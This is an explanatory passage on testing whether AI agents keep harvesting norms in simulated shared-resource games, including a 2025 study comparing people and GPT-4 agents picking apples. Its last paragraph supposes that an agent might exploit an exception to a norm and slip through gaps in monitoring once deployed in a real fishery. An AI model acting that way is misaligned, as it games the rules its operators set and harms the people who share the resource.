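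Average harvests can hide how results depend on the starting stock and the number of compliant agents. If five runs harvest 700,000 units each and five harvest 20,000 each, the average is 360,000, which is far from the result of any run. A designer should report results separately for each value of these two conditions.

### What the tests can show about people and deployed agents

A simulation can show that a norm is enough to prevent collapse under stated conditions, and a single collapse can refute the claim that the norm always works. A simulation can also run the same lake with and without the norm, which is impossible in a real fishery. But it can't predict how much real fishers would catch under that norm. The Colombian villagers' harvests depended on whether they could talk to each other or had an official limit, and that difference has no equivalent for agents trained only on their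 own catch.

Researchers can narrow the gap by having people play the same game as the agents. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), people and GPT-4 agents harvested apples with the same limited view of the map, which a program described to GPT-4 in text. One to three times per episode, the game removed each apple with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, except on trees with only one apple left. Both people and agents faced the mildest disruptions first and the harshest last, so practice may have offset some of the damage from the harsher ones. The players also had no livelihood at stake, unlike many people who harvest a real shared resource.

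A failed simulation test is more informative than a passed one about how agents will behave once deployed. An agent that exploits an exception to the norm in a simple simulated lake might well do the same in a real fishery, but an agent that passes every test may still meet growth rates, competitors or gaps in monitoring that the designer never simulated. The operator would therefore need to measure the real fish stock as well as the agents' compliance.
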